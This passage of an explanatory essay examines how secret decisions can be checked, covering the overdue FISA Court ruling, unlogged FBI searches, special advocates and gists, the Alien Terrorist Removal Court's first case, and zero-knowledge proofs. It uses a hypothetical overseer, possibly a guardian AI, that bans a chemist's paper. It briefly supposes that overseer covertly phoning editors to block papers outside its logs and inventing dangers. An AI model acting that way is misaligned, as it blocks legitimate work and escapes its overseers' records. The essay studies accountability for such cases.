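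The 180-day deadline for publishing the ruling passed on 13 September. Todd Blanche, then acting Attorney General, had told senators in July that he expected to meet it. On 26 October Wyden and another Democrat, Adam Schiff, accused the administration of breaking the law by hiding the ruling. They asked for its release and for the names of the officials responsible by 6 November. Also on 26 October, 23 civil liberties groups urged Congress not to renew section 702 while the ruling stayed secret.

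The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had requested the ruling on 7 October under the Freedom of Information Act. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the intelligence director's office agreed to handle the request quickly and then stopped replying. EPIC sued on 24 November. It points out that the ruling is now the only legal document keeping the programme running. On 4 December, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reported that Congress still hadn't decided whether to renew the programme through the annual defence bill.

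The government may have had a legitimate reason for the delay. An appeal was apparently under way, and a full description of the filters might help foreign spies. But the law lets officials publish a summary of the court's legal conclusions, and Blanche evidently thought in July that they could release something in time. The year before, they published the court's ruling of 18 March 2025 in September, two days before the deadline (ODNI, 2025). In that ruling, the court said the FBI's record seemed to be improving.

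Two rulings don't prove that officials publish praise and hide criticism. The deadline was still useful, because without it nobody could have said the ruling was late, and the senators and EPIC would have had a much weaker complaint.

### The searches that nobody logged

The ruling, if the press has described it correctly, also changes what the compliance figures mean. The fact sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) explains that its 98.9 per cent rate covers searches that the FBI identified and the Justice Department reviewed. Reviewers can't include a search that no system recorded as one. Jake Laperruque makes this objection in Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, arguing that agencies could use filters to avoid both the audits and the yearly count. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, had told Congress that the bureau's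 searches were over 99 per cent compliant.

It doesn't take many unlogged searches to spoil the rate. Take 7,400 logged searches, of which 98.5 per cent followed the rules. That is 7,289 proper searches and 111 improper ones. Now suppose that analysts also ran *U* searches through filters, with no approval, no written reason and no record. All of those broke the rules, whatever the analysts' motives, so the true rate is

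7,289 ÷ (7,400 + *U*).

| Unlogged searches (invented figures) | All searches | True compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,400 | 98.5% |
| 100 | 7,500 | 97.2% |
| 1,000 | 8,400 | 86.8% |
| 7,400 | 14,800 | about 49% |
| 50,000 | 57,400 | 12.7% |

The official rate would be 98.5 per cent in every row. The lowest and highest official figures, 98.5 and 98.9 per cent, differ by about 30 searches in 7,400, so even a few dozen unlogged searches would matter more than the improvement the government advertised.

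Nobody outside the government knows *U*, and a simplification in the table may exaggerate its effect. The FBI's yearly total counts unique search terms, so six searches for the same email address count as one. The number of logged searches is therefore probably higher than 7,400, and it would take more unlogged searches to lower the rate by the same amount.

Analysts can also break the rules without snooping. Perhaps 98.5 per cent of the unlogged searches had a good intelligence purpose too, and the analysts only skipped the paperwork, but a reviewer would use that paperwork to find out. The sharp fall in searches since 2023 is hard to interpret for the same reason. Agents may have become more careful, or some may have started filtering instead of searching.

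To estimate *U*, auditors would have to start from a record that the analysts' choices don't affect. For example, the computers could log every message that anyone opens. Auditors could then pick opened messages at random and look for the approved search that led to each one. If they couldn't find one for 12 of 100 messages, they would know something was wrong, even if every logged search was perfect.

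The chemist's overseer could have the same gap in its records. It might log 1,000 orders, let a judge read every file and have a compliance rate of 98.5 per cent. If it had also quietly phoned journal editors to request the rejection of 500 papers, those requests wouldn't be in the log. The judge would do better to start with a random sample of rejected papers and ask the editors whether anyone had called to request the rejections.

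## Can a cleared advocate or a summary stand in for full disclosure?

The chemist could spot mistakes in the overseer's file that a judge would miss, but nobody can safely show it to her. Britain, Canada and the United States have tried two partial solutions. A lawyer with a security clearance can read the file and argue on her behalf, or the overseer can give her a gist, a summary of the secret evidence that omits the sensitive parts.

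### A lawyer who has to stop talking to the client

In 1990 the British government decided to deport Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist, to India on national security grounds. He couldn't appeal to a court that had read the evidence. Instead, a panel of advisers heard him without a lawyer, told him only the outline of the case and gave the Home Secretary non-binding advice that Chahal never saw. In *Chahal v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that this wasn't an adequate review. The judges noted that Canada used a security-cleared lawyer to help test secret evidence. Parliament took up the idea in 1997 when it created the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), a court for national security deportations.

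A British special advocate's work goes roughly like this:

1. The Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, appoints a barrister with a security clearance.
2. The advocate meets the person and his ordinary lawyers, who have read only the open evidence. She can ask them anything.
3. The government gives her the secret evidence. From then on she can't discuss the case with the person unless the court allows it, although he can still write to her.
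4. In a closed session, she argues that the government could safely disclose more of the evidence, or at least a gist of it.
5. At the closed part of the main hearing, she cross-examines the government's witnesses and argues that the secret evidence doesn't prove its case. The person and his own lawyers wait outside.

The advocate represents the person's interests, unlike an amicus at the FISA Court, but the person can't instruct or dismiss her. Her greatest handicap is the ban on contacting him. She may read in the file that an informant saw him at a certain café in March. He may have been in hospital that week, but she can't ask him without permission. The government sees any request for permission and can object. The request could also reveal where she thinks the government's case is weak, so advocates seldom make one.

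An advocate can still catch errors that nobody else is in a position to see. In 2006 it emerged that British officials had linked the same false passport to two different men in separate SIAC cases. The same special advocate happened to be working on both cases and noticed the conflict. If each case had had a different advocate, both accounts might have gone unchallenged.

### How much the person has to know

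After the September 2001 attacks, Britain detained foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In *A and others v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that a special advocate could make up for secret evidence only if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions. Some detainees knew enough because the government had told them details such as which suspects they had allegedly met, when and where. Of the four who didn't, two knew that the government accused them of raising money for terrorists, but the evidence connecting the money to terrorism was secret. The other two had been told little more than the allegation that they belonged to certain extremist groups.

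Later that year, in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)*, Britain's highest court applied the same rule to control orders, which placed suspects under curfews and other restrictions. The government could hide its sources and the details of its evidence, but it couldn't disclose only general assertions and rely on secret evidence to decide the case. The government had argued that disclosure was unnecessary if the secret case was too strong for any answer to make a difference. The judges were wary of this, because a case that looks unanswerable may turn out to have an answer. Lord Hoffmann thought the European court had got the law wrong, but accepted that he had to follow its ruling.

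A British judge can't force the government to disclose the gist of secret evidence, but can bar the government from relying on that evidence if it refuses. In the case of a terrorism suspect known as AF, the Home Secretary lifted his control order rather than tell him more about the case against him.

British courts have held that the rule doesn't cover deportation appeals, even though Parliament first created special advocates for those appeals. Kashif Tariq, an immigration officer, lost his security clearance after police arrested two of his relatives, and he claimed discrimination. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the Home Office could defend itself with secret evidence without giving him the minimum disclosure the rule requires, partly because his liberty wasn't at stake. A ban on publishing a paper doesn't take away the chemist's liberty either, so she couldn't count on the rule.

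Canada, which had inspired the British system, had meanwhile adopted a procedure in which only the judge saw the secret evidence against foreigners facing deportation. Its Supreme Court struck this down in *Charkaoui v Canada* (2007), and Parliament introduced special advocates the next year. In *Canada v Harkat* (2014), the court upheld the new system but required a minimum of disclosure. The person must know the essence of the case against them. If revealing it would be unsafe, the government must withdraw the evidence concerned, even if that ends the proceedings. The court also expected judges to be generous in granting advocates' requests to contact the person. Canada therefore applies a minimum-disclosure rule to deportation cases, which British courts have declined to do.

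### Do the advocates make a difference?

The best evidence that special advocates make a difference comes from Adil Charkaoui's case. In 2009, after special advocates had contested the secrecy of the evidence against him, a judge ordered the government to disclose more of it. The government instead withdrew the material and conceded that the remaining evidence wasn't enough to support its case, which then collapsed.

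British successes are harder to credit to special advocates. In 2011 the Special Immigration Appeals Commission rejected MI5's claim that Katia Zatuliveter, a Russian who had worked for a British member of parliament, was a spy. Special advocates took part, but they argued in closed session, so outsiders can't judge how much they contributed.

The advocates are among the system's sharpest critics. When ministers proposed extending closed hearings to ordinary civil lawsuits in 2011, most serving special advocates objected that the procedure was inherently unfair. They complained about the ban on contact and the government's late disclosure, and said that in practice they couldn't call their own witnesses or experts. Ministers replied that without closed hearings, judges would have to exclude the secret evidence and some cases couldn't go ahead. That is a fair point, as Khaled El-Masri's lawsuit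 in the United States illustrates. Parliament approved the extension in 2013.

Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge, reviewed the first five years of these civil hearings for the government. His 2022 report accepted that closed hearings could work but recommended practical improvements, including better support for special advocates. The advocates later complained that the government was slow to respond. Ouseley's view is compatible with theirs, because he was judging whether the hearings could work, while they were comparing them with an open trial.

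The *Bank Mellat* case (2013) raises a different doubt, about whether secret evidence matters as much as officials claim. In 2009 the Treasury banned British financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank it accused of helping to finance Iran's nuclear programme. A lower court had kept part of its judgment secret. The government urged the UK Supreme Court to read that part, and the justices voted six to three to hold a closed hearing. Lord Neuberger, the court's president, said afterwards that the hearing had been pointless because nothing in the closed judgment could have affected the justices' reasoning on the appeal.

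The bank won by five votes to four. The majority held that the Treasury had not justified singling it out from comparable Iranian banks. The justices could see from the open evidence that claim 5, even-handedness, failed.

### Substitutes in criminal trials

American criminal courts use a stricter test for summaries. Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980, partly because defendants with access to secrets could threaten to reveal them at trial unless prosecutors dropped the charges. Under the act, the defence tells the court before trial which classified information it wants to use, and the judge then decides in a closed hearing what is relevant.

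The government can offer to replace a classified document with a summary, or with an admission of the facts that the document would tend to prove. Suppose an informant's report places the defendant in Cairo on 3 May, which would give him an alibi. The government could admit that he was in Cairo that day without mentioning the informant. The judge accepts a substitute only if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to defend himself. If no substitute meets that standard and the Attorney General still refuses to disclose the document, the judge can dismiss the charges or decide the disputed point against the government.

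Summaries helped Zacarias Moussaoui, an al-Qaeda member who pleaded guilty to conspiring with the group. He wanted testimony from captured al-Qaeda leaders, but the government wouldn't produce them. His lawyers instead read summaries of the prisoners' interrogations to the jury, which spared his life in 2006.

The British rule requires that the person be able to answer the allegations, while the American act requires that he be about as well off as he would be with the document. The act also usually makes the government bear the consequences of secrecy, which can include losing its case, whereas in *Reynolds* the widows bore them.

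### The first case in a thirty-year-old court

A few months before the *Chahal* judgment, Congress created the Alien Terrorist Removal Court, which can deport foreigners on classified evidence and uses both gists and cleared lawyers. Gavoor and Belsan (2019), in *The Forgotten FISA Court*, recount that three successive administrations had pressed for the court, yet it heard no cases in its first 23 years. According to Financial Express' *Trump admin activates 30-year-old 'Alien Terrorist Removal Court'*, the Justice Department had reviewed about 100 possible cases by 2000 and decided that ordinary immigration law was enough. Vladeck (2026), in *The Alien Terrorist Removal Court's First Case*, thinks doubts about the court's constitutionality were also a large part of the reason it went unused.

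The Congressional Research Service's *The Alien Terrorist Removal Court* (2026) describes a procedure that begins when the Attorney General files a sealed application. A judge reviews it in private without hearing from the person the government wants to deport. The judge grants it if they find probable cause to believe that the person meets the legal definition of an "alien terrorist" and that ordinary deportation proceedings would endanger national security. The government must then prove at a public hearing that the person more likely than not meets the definition.

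For that hearing, the government writes an unclassified summary of its secret evidence. The judge decides whether the summary would let the person prepare a defence. If it wouldn't, the government can revise it, and if the revision also fails, the case normally ends. But the case can continue without a summary if the judge finds that the person's presence in the country and the summary would each probably cause serious and irreparable harm to national security, or kill or seriously injure someone.

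This exception is unusually relevant to the chemist because it covers cases where even a summary would be dangerous. Congress gave permanent residents who are denied a summary a cleared "special attorney", who can read the secret evidence and dispute its accuracy but can't reveal it to them or their other lawyers. An appeals court can also review the facts afresh. Other foreigners don't get a special attorney, and Vladeck points out that the government could deport some of them without ever telling them why. He thinks people with substantial lawful ties to the United States but no green card have the strongest constitutional objection.

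The Justice Department filed its first application on 15 July 2026. The public version was one page long and didn't name the person. Chief Judge Joan Ericksen heard the government's lawyers the next day and asked them how the person's alleged actions fitted the sections of the law they relied on. She wrote that their answers had persuaded her the government could benefit from "more thoughtful consideration", and told them to submit more facts and legal analysis. Like the FISA Court's judges, she found a weakness in the legal argument without hearing from the other side.

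She later granted the application, and on 28 July the FBI arrested Nazira Haji Zada, a 47-year-old Afghan and permanent resident living in Texas. Her son and son-in-law had pleaded guilty over a plan to attack Americans on election day in 2024. Prosecutors had never charged her with a crime.

At the first public hearing, on 30 July, Ericksen had to ask the government's lawyer three times to explain the allegations in plain English before he read out most of the unclassified summary (Beck 2026, *Dispatch*). It alleged that Haji Zada had pledged loyalty to the Islamic State, supported the plot, indoctrinated her children and hidden from her husband a plan to move to the group's territory. Her lawyer complained that the summary was only a few paragraphs long.

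The Straits Times' *Secretive US court meant to deport alleged terrorists hears first case* quotes the FBI's reason for secrecy, that disclosure would help terrorists avoid detection or would reveal intelligence sources. A gist can protect that kind of secret. But a summary alleging that the woman "supported" a plot, without specifying how, resembles the vague allegations that failed in *A and others*. By that standard, the government should probably have told her roughly what she allegedly did and when.

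A government press release made a more specific allegation, that she had signed a contract to sell the family's house. Prosecutors had earlier described the sale as a way to pay for weapons. NOTUS's *A Judge Demanded More Info From the U.S* reports that defence lawyers in the earlier criminal case had traced the claim about the sale to messages from the son-in-law, who later told the FBI that they were false. Property records showed that the family still owned the house. This doesn't prove that she didn't sign a contract, but the detail gave her lawyers something to investigate, whereas they could do very little with the word "supported".

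The lawyers also argued over who could read the classified evidence. Ericksen said she would presume that cleared public defenders could see it, and would need a "pretty strong reason" to decide otherwise. She planned to follow the methods of the Classified Information Procedures Act. The government pointed to the exception that lets a hearing continue without a summary, and told the defenders it wouldn't hand over the evidence without a court order. The defenders protested that they would have to argue for Haji Zada's release "completely blind".

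On 10 August Ericksen postponed the release hearing and ordered the government to list every classified item and explain why showing it to the defence lawyers would endanger national security. This was a good test of claim 4, the need for secrecy, because an official can't justify withholding a whole file by pointing to one dangerous page. In *Request for Public Filing*, the defenders Kramer, Farley and Petras (2026) made a similar complaint about the unclassified evidence, objecting that the government had marked all the electronic material it gave them "confidential", although the court's order reserved that label for portions containing sensitive information.

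The court never settled these questions. In the Alien Terrorist Removal Court's *Order* (2026) of 17 August, Ericksen scheduled the release hearing for 27 August and left the constitutional challenges for later. Three days later, Ericksen's *Order* (2026) postponed the hearing again at both sides' request. She also issued a removal order that day, but it stayed under seal until Haji Zada had reached Afghanistan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Afghan woman whose case was the first for a long-dormant court* (2026).

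The Justice Department announced the deportation on 11 September. CBS News' *Afghan woman in Texas dubbed an "alien terrorist" is deported* reports the department's claims that the woman had conceded she was an alien terrorist and waived her appeal, and that it had given her lawyers half a terabyte of documents. Her lawyers said that her consent wasn't an endorsement of the court, and that the government had refused to show them the evidence it meant to use. Outsiders can't tell from her concession whether the allegations are true, because a person might also concede to avoid waiting in jail while her lawyers fight over access to the evidence.

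### One more person who knows

A gist would help the chemist if the overseer were hiding a source or a method of detection. Suppose an informant has reported that a foreign weapons programme wants a purification method like hers. The overseer could tell her about the programme's interest without naming the informant, unless so few people knew about it that the gist would expose the informant anyway. She might reply that her method works only on a few grams at a time, so a weapons programme couldn't use it.

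A gist can't safely replace full disclosure when the allegation is itself dangerous to disclose. Telling the chemist "Your third step removes the impurity that usually ruins the weapon" is already a summary, and it would teach her how to make the weapon. The *AF (No 3)* rule works for terrorism suspects partly because the allegations concern their own conduct. A man who met a terrorist in March learns from the gist only that the government knows about the meeting. If a court applied the rule to the chemist anyway, even an honest and competent overseer would have to reveal the danger or give up a justified ban.

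A special advocate could still help her, largely because the advocate would interview her before opening the file. The advocate could write down the exact compound, every step of the method and the names of other laboratories doing similar work, and would then notice if the file described a different compound. The advocate could also ask whether cutting one passage would be enough, and whether the overseer had let a rival publish.

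The advocate would have more trouble judging the hazard itself. Few lawyers can tell whether removing an impurity would help someone build a weapon, so she would need a chemist of her own. The chemist would be another person who knows the secret, and would be better able to use it. The advocate also couldn't safely ask her client a question such as "Does the third step work with a cheaper solvent?", because it would draw attention to the third step. She could hide the question among forty others covering the whole method, but they would all have to sound equally important.

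An advocate can get unjustified bans lifted, but she might also leak the secrets she reads. Suppose she reviews 1,000 bans in the proportions the chemist started with: 700 from honest and competent overseers, 200 from mistaken ones and 100 from self-serving ones. If she gets half of the 300 unjustified bans lifted, she frees 150 harmless papers. She also reads a real secret in 900 cases, because a mistaken overseer's file describes a compound that really is dangerous. If she has a 1 per cent chance of leaking each secret, she leaks about nine. She then does more harm than good if one leak is worse than about 17 unjustified bans. If a leak is 999 times as bad as an unjustified ban, she does more good than harm only if her chance of leaking each secret is below about 1 in 6,000.

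These numbers are invented, and they leave out a major benefit. An overseer that expects an advocate to read its files has a reason to check them first, so it may issue fewer unjustified bans. Still, the calculation suggests that an advocate is easiest to justify for moderately dangerous secrets and hardest to justify for the worst ones. Using the same few advocates repeatedly would limit how many people know the secrets, and would make it more likely that one of them notices a contradiction between two files, as with the false passport. But each advocate would also have more secrets to leak.

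A cleared advocate might be the first human to learn the secret if the overseer is a guardian AI, whereas some officials already know it if the overseer is human. It would therefore make sense to show her less when the overseer is an AI. She could check that the compound named in the file is the one her client named, and see how the AI had treated similar papers, without reading why the compound is dangerous. That would be enough to catch the AI confusing one compound with another, but not to catch it misjudging or inventing a danger.

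## Can a claim be proved without showing its content?

Letting a cleared advocate read a secret file adds one more person who knows the secret. Cryptographers can check some claims about a hidden file without reading it, using two basic tools. A commitment is a published code that fixes a hidden document so that anyone can detect a later change. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

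### Fixing a document without showing it

*Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) compares a commitment to a locked box. The overseer locks a written note in the box and hands the box over, but keeps the key. Nobody can read the note until the overseer gives up the key, and the overseer can't alter it in the meantime.

The overseer can use arithmetic instead of the box. Suppose it has eleven draft rules, numbered 0 to 10, and wants to commit to rule 5 without announcing it. It picks a random number from 0 to 10, say 7, and calculates 2⁵ × 3⁷, which is 69,984. It divides this by 23 and publishes the remainder, 18. Later it announces "rule 5, random number 7", and anyone can repeat the calculation and get 18.

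The published 18 doesn't reveal which rule was chosen, because each of the eleven rules would produce it with the right random number. Rule 6 does so with the random number 0, since 2⁶ × 3⁰ is 64, which also leaves a remainder of 18. In this toy version, the overseer could therefore switch to rule 6 afterwards and nobody would know. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second pair of rule and random number that gives the same remainder.

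The overseer can also commit to a document by running it through a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short code. It has to add a long random string to the text first. Without it, if the text were only the number of the one dangerous option among 1,024, a reader could hash all 1,024 numbers and see which code matched.

A commitment would address one of the chemist's worries, that the overseer wrote the secret rule after banning her paper. It could also protect people from undisclosed changes to secret software. Bamberger and colleagues discuss FST, a forensic DNA analysis program whose code was apparently altered without disclosure. If the laboratory had published a commitment to the version experts approved, a court could later have checked whether it was still using that version.

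### Proving something about it

To explain zero-knowledge proofs, Bamberger and colleagues adapt a story by the mathematician Ron Aharoni. A mathematician's friend boasts that he can count the needles on a pine tree at a glance. She lets him look at the tree, secretly pulls off a handful of needles, then lets him look again and asks how many she took. If she takes between 1 and 100, a bluffer has a 1 in 100 chance of guessing correctly once and a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing correctly twice. She becomes convinced that he can count the needles, but the only number she learns is how many she took, which she could have counted herself.

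The story meets the three requirements for a zero-knowledge proof. An honest person with a true claim passes. Someone with a false claim almost always fails, and the checker can make the chance of a false claim passing as small as she likes by repeating the test. The checker learns only that the claim is true.

The same trick works for any claim that a computer program can check, provided the prover has the evidence that the program would accept. In one method, mathematicians turn the program into a network of dots joined by lines. The prover can colour the dots with three colours, so that no line joins two dots of the same colour, only if she has valid evidence. She then proves that she has such a colouring:

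1. She swaps the three colours around at random and publishes a commitment to the colour of each dot.
2. The checker picks a line at random, and she opens the commitments for the dots at its two ends.
3. If the colours match, he rejects her claim. If they differ, they start again, and she swaps the colours afresh.

Suppose the network has ten lines. If the prover doesn't have a valid colouring, at least one line joins two points of the same colour, so she passes each round with a probability of at most nine in ten, and all of 100 rounds with a probability of at most about one in 38,000. The checker sees two different colours in each round, but he can't combine what he sees across rounds because the colours keep changing.

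Newer methods replace the rounds with one short proof that the prover publishes and anyone can check. This suits an overseer that has to convince a whole country.

### Secret records under secret laws

Shafi Goldwasser, one of the inventors of zero-knowledge proofs, later applied them to secret law with Sunoo Park. Their 2017 paper, *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, proposes that officials record their actions on a blockchain, a shared public log that nobody can quietly rewrite. The log would hold cryptographic commitments instead of readable records. Officials would prove to the public that the hidden records obeyed the rules, even when the rules were hidden too.

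The public would learn that a record existed by a certain date and complied with a rule. Officials couldn't backdate a record, and they would have to account for deleting one. In a variant, an agency could owe a fee for breaking a rule, and the log would enforce payment without revealing what the agency had done.

Requiring such proofs would catch an official who departs from a secret rule, but it can't reveal that the rule itself is outrageous. If the NSA had proved each month that its collection of phone records followed the FISA Court's secret reading of "relevant", the proofs would have been valid, but the public still wouldn't have known what that reading allowed.

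An overseer could make its proof more useful by also proving something about the hidden rule. It could show the chemist, for example, that the rule doesn't cover articles about laboratory funding. She would then know that the rule has at least one limit, which is more than she learns from "we may forbid anything dangerous".

Some cryptographers criticized the proposal in a mailing-list thread named after the paper. Carboni (2018) complained that it ignored how secrecy works in practice, since officials black out company names even in the decisions they release. Gutmann (2018) replied that researchers with a neat idea have to invent a problem for it to get published. Carboni has a point, because officials who won't release a company's name may not volunteer for cryptographic audits either. Gutmann's complaint doesn't fit this field very well, because an American judge had already described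 such a problem from his own experience.

### Sealed orders on a public ledger

Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, handled requests for surveillance in criminal investigations. Judges often seal orders that require technology companies to hand over customers' data, and forbid the companies from telling those customers. Smith complained that courts forgot to unseal old orders, that hardly anyone appealed, and that nobody knew how much surveillance there was. He suggested publishing a cover sheet for each sealed order, with details such as the suspected crime and the date the seal would end.

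Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, built a cryptographic version called AUDIT. Everyone posts to a public ledger that allows additions but no changes:

- A judge who issues an order posts a commitment to it and the date when the seal expires.
- The police or another agency posts a commitment to the request that it sends to the company, and proves that the request matches an order.
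- The company posts a commitment to the data that it hands over, and proves that it gave only what the order covered.

When the seal expires, the judge can open the commitment, and the public can check that she has released the original order. She can still refuse to open it, so MIT News goes a little too far in calling the commitment an "iron-clad promise" to make the request public later. But everyone can see that an order exists and when its seal was due to end, so they know what to ask for.

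The agency can adjust how much its proof reveals. The least revealing version shows only that the agency knows what is inside its commitment and could open it. A more informative version might show that the email address in the agency's request is the same as the address in a particular judge's order. A suspect could learn from this which judge approved the surveillance and when, so the agency can instead prove that the address matches the address in one of up to 1,000 recent orders, without revealing which one.

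Even posting a commitment can reveal something. If a judge in a quiet district suddenly posts one, a local gang might guess that the police are watching it. AUDIT therefore lets judges sign as "some court in this region", or leave the posting to a higher court.

#### Adding up numbers that nobody shares

Judges can also publish totals without telling anyone their own figures. Suppose one judge issued 7 orders and another issued 4. Each splits her figure into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, and sends one number to each of three appeal courts:

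| | Court A | Court B | Court C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 20 | −31 | 18 | 7 |
| Second judge | −12 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Sum | 8 | −22 | 25 | 11 |

Each appeal court publishes only the sum of the numbers it received, and anyone can add these sums to get 11. No appeal court can work out either judge's figure from those numbers. The real design uses the twelve regional appeal courts, and the figures stay private as long as at least one of the twelve is honest. It can also compute other figures, such as how many judges ordered data from Google more than ten times.

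Frankle and colleagues wanted the system to cope with the whole federal judiciary, which has about 900 judges. They measured these costs on a computer with 16 processor cores:

| Task | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Computing a total for 1,000 judges | Under 20 seconds |
| Creating a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking that two commitments match | A few milliseconds |
| Checking a match with one of 1,000 orders | About a third of a second |
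| Size of a proof, not counting the commitments | 287 bytes |

Counting how many judges exceed a threshold took longer, up to tens of minutes for about 250 judges, which is still acceptable for a report that appears once or twice a year. The experiments used invented data and simulated all the courts on one machine, so they show that the system needs little computing power but not whether busy judges would use it properly.

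I̶t isn't clear that any court has tried.

 The project page, Frankle and colleagues' *AUDIT*, listed no court that had adopted the system when it was checked in July 2026.

#### What the ledger misses

A Brooklyn prosecutor was charged in 2016 with forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under AUDIT, the prosecutor couldn't have produced a valid proof for the requests, because there was no real order behind them.

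But the ledger contains only what people post, and Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that no technology can force a log to match real events. They rely on the agency and the company to report each other. For example, a company would notice if an agency's request differed from the one on the ledger. If the two collude, they can post nothing, or post a false but consistent story. The remaining safeguard is a trial, where a judge can ask whether the evidence has a matching record on the ledger.

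Frankle and colleagues suggest extending AUDIT to the FISA Court, where that safeguard is weaker because much of the intelligence never reaches a trial. AUDIT could have proved that every logged search for an American had a supervisor's approval, but it wouldn't have counted the searches that the FBI reportedly ran through filters without logging them. It wouldn't have helped Carter Page either, because the FBI had court orders to monitor him and its proofs would have been valid despite the errors in its applications.

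The proofs are also trustworthy only if the keys for making and checking them are generated honestly. Whoever generates the keys must destroy the random numbers used to create them, because anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs of false statements. Frankle and colleagues propose that several institutions, such as the Supreme Court and the courts' administrative office, generate the keys together, which is safe if at least one of them behaves honestly.

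### Recognising a warhead without seeing inside

Arms inspectors have a physical version of the overseer's problem. If a country promises to dismantle 100 nuclear warheads, inspectors need to know that it isn't dismantling dummies and keeping the real ones. But the country won't let them examine a warhead closely enough to learn its design.

One solution is an "information barrier", a device that measures a warhead in secret and displays only a pass or a fail. The inspectors have to trust that the country being inspected hasn't rigged the device, and the country has to trust that the device doesn't store the measurements. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that these barriers complicate inspections and that the equipment is hard to certify. They wanted a method that never records the secret.

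*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014) describes how to check that an item is a genuine warhead without revealing its design. The protocol compares the item with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through each one into a set of detectors, which count the neutrons that arrive. Those counts would normally form a picture of the inside. To prevent this, the host country secretly preloads the detectors with the "negative" of the picture, so that a genuine warhead brings every detector up to the same total.

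Here is how it works with three detectors and a target of 5,000 (the individual counts are invented):

| Detector | Preloaded count | Added by a true match | Total | Added by a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,800 | 1,200 | 5,000 | 1,200 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 1,900 | 3,100 | 5,000 | 3,600 | 5,500 |
| 3 | 2,600 | 2,400 | 5,000 | 2,400 | 5,000 |

With a true match, the inspector sees 5,000 three times. He would see the same for any other warhead design if the host had preloaded the right negative, so he learns nothing about this design from the readings. Real counts vary by chance, typically by about 70 either way at this level, but an extra 500 would stand out.

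The host could try to cheat by preloading the detectors with the negative of the fake. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the test item. If the host has tailored one set to the fake, there is an even chance that the inspector uses it on the genuine warhead and gets the wrong readings. In Glaser (2015), the inspector has 50 per cent confidence after one round and 95 per cent after five. A cheating host has a 1 in 32 chance of escaping detection in all five rounds.

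Philippe and colleagues later tested the idea in a laboratory, using fast neutrons and non-electronic detectors. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports that the method could confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. Leaving out electronics matters because a computer chip could conceal cheating or secretly store a measurement. The experiment used ordinary test objects, and inspectors would still need a reference warhead they trusted. They might take one from a missile on active duty, since a country has little reason to deploy fake warheads.

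### Screening DNA against a hidden list

SecureDNA is closer to the chemist's overseer because it refuses requests. It screens orders for custom-made DNA against a list of hazards, and its designers wanted it to work even if publishing an entry would be dangerous. The MIT Media Lab says the aim is to screen every order "ideally without disclosing what we're looking for". *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes how SecureDNA does this while also hiding customers' orders, which may be trade secrets.

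The DNA company's software cuts an order into short pieces, disguises each one, and sends them to several keyservers, computers that each hold part of a secret key. Together, the keyservers turn each disguised piece into a code without having access to the original piece. The software then removes the disguise and sends the codes to a database, which checks them against the codes of known hazards.

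An example with small numbers shows how a keyserver can encode something it can't read. Suppose a piece of DNA corresponds to the number 4, and the only keyserver has the secret key 5. As before, everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23.

1. The software disguises the 4 by cubing it. That makes 64, so it sends the remainder, 18.
2. The keyserver raises 18 to the power of its key, 5, and returns the remainder, 3.
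3. The software raises 3 to the fourth power, which undoes the cubing. That makes 81, and the remainder is 12.

The keyserver would have got the same 12 from the original 4, because 4⁵ is 1,024, which leaves 12. But it only ever saw 18, and the software never saw the key. (With numbers this small, either side could find the other's secret by trial and error.)

| Who | What they can see |
|---|---|
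| Customer | Her own order and whether it passed |
| DNA company | The order and the result, but not the list |
| Keyservers | Disguised pieces |
| Database | Codes, and which of them match |

Experts can add a hazard in the same way, by putting it through the keyservers. Only the codes go into the database, so the people who run the system needn't learn what the new entry is. The company also gets a signed receipt showing which version of the list it used, so an inspector can later check that it wasn't an old one.

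If the system refuses a legitimate researcher, she can get an exemption token, a digital permit that lets approved people order particular sequences. This helps her continue her work, but she still doesn't learn whether the entry that stopped her belongs on the list. Someone also has to decide that she is entitled to the token.

Whoever adds entries could abuse this secrecy by including a harmless sequence that a rival company needs, and the people running the database would see only another code. According to Baum and colleagues, every entry on the list was already a publicly known hazard, so outsiders could in principle have checked the reasons for including it. They could not do this if experts started adding secret hazards.

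### What the chemist would learn from a proof

All these methods can prove that a hidden record meets a stated condition, but not that the record is true or that the condition is wise. If the overseer has confused the chemist's compound with a similar one, it can commit to its mistaken file and prove, correctly, that the file describes a dangerous compound. A self-serving overseer that had made up the file could offer her the same proof as an honest and competent one.

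How much a proof helps therefore depends on which of the five claims she wants to check.

**Authority** is the easiest claim to prove. The overseer can publish its rule, commit to its file on her paper, and prove that the file puts the paper in a category the rule covers. If the rule is secret, the overseer can at least prove that it fixed the rule before issuing the order. Bamberger and colleagues quote earlier work by Joshua Kroll and others, who hoped such proofs would show the public that officials were following a predetermined policy and not an "arbitrary whim".

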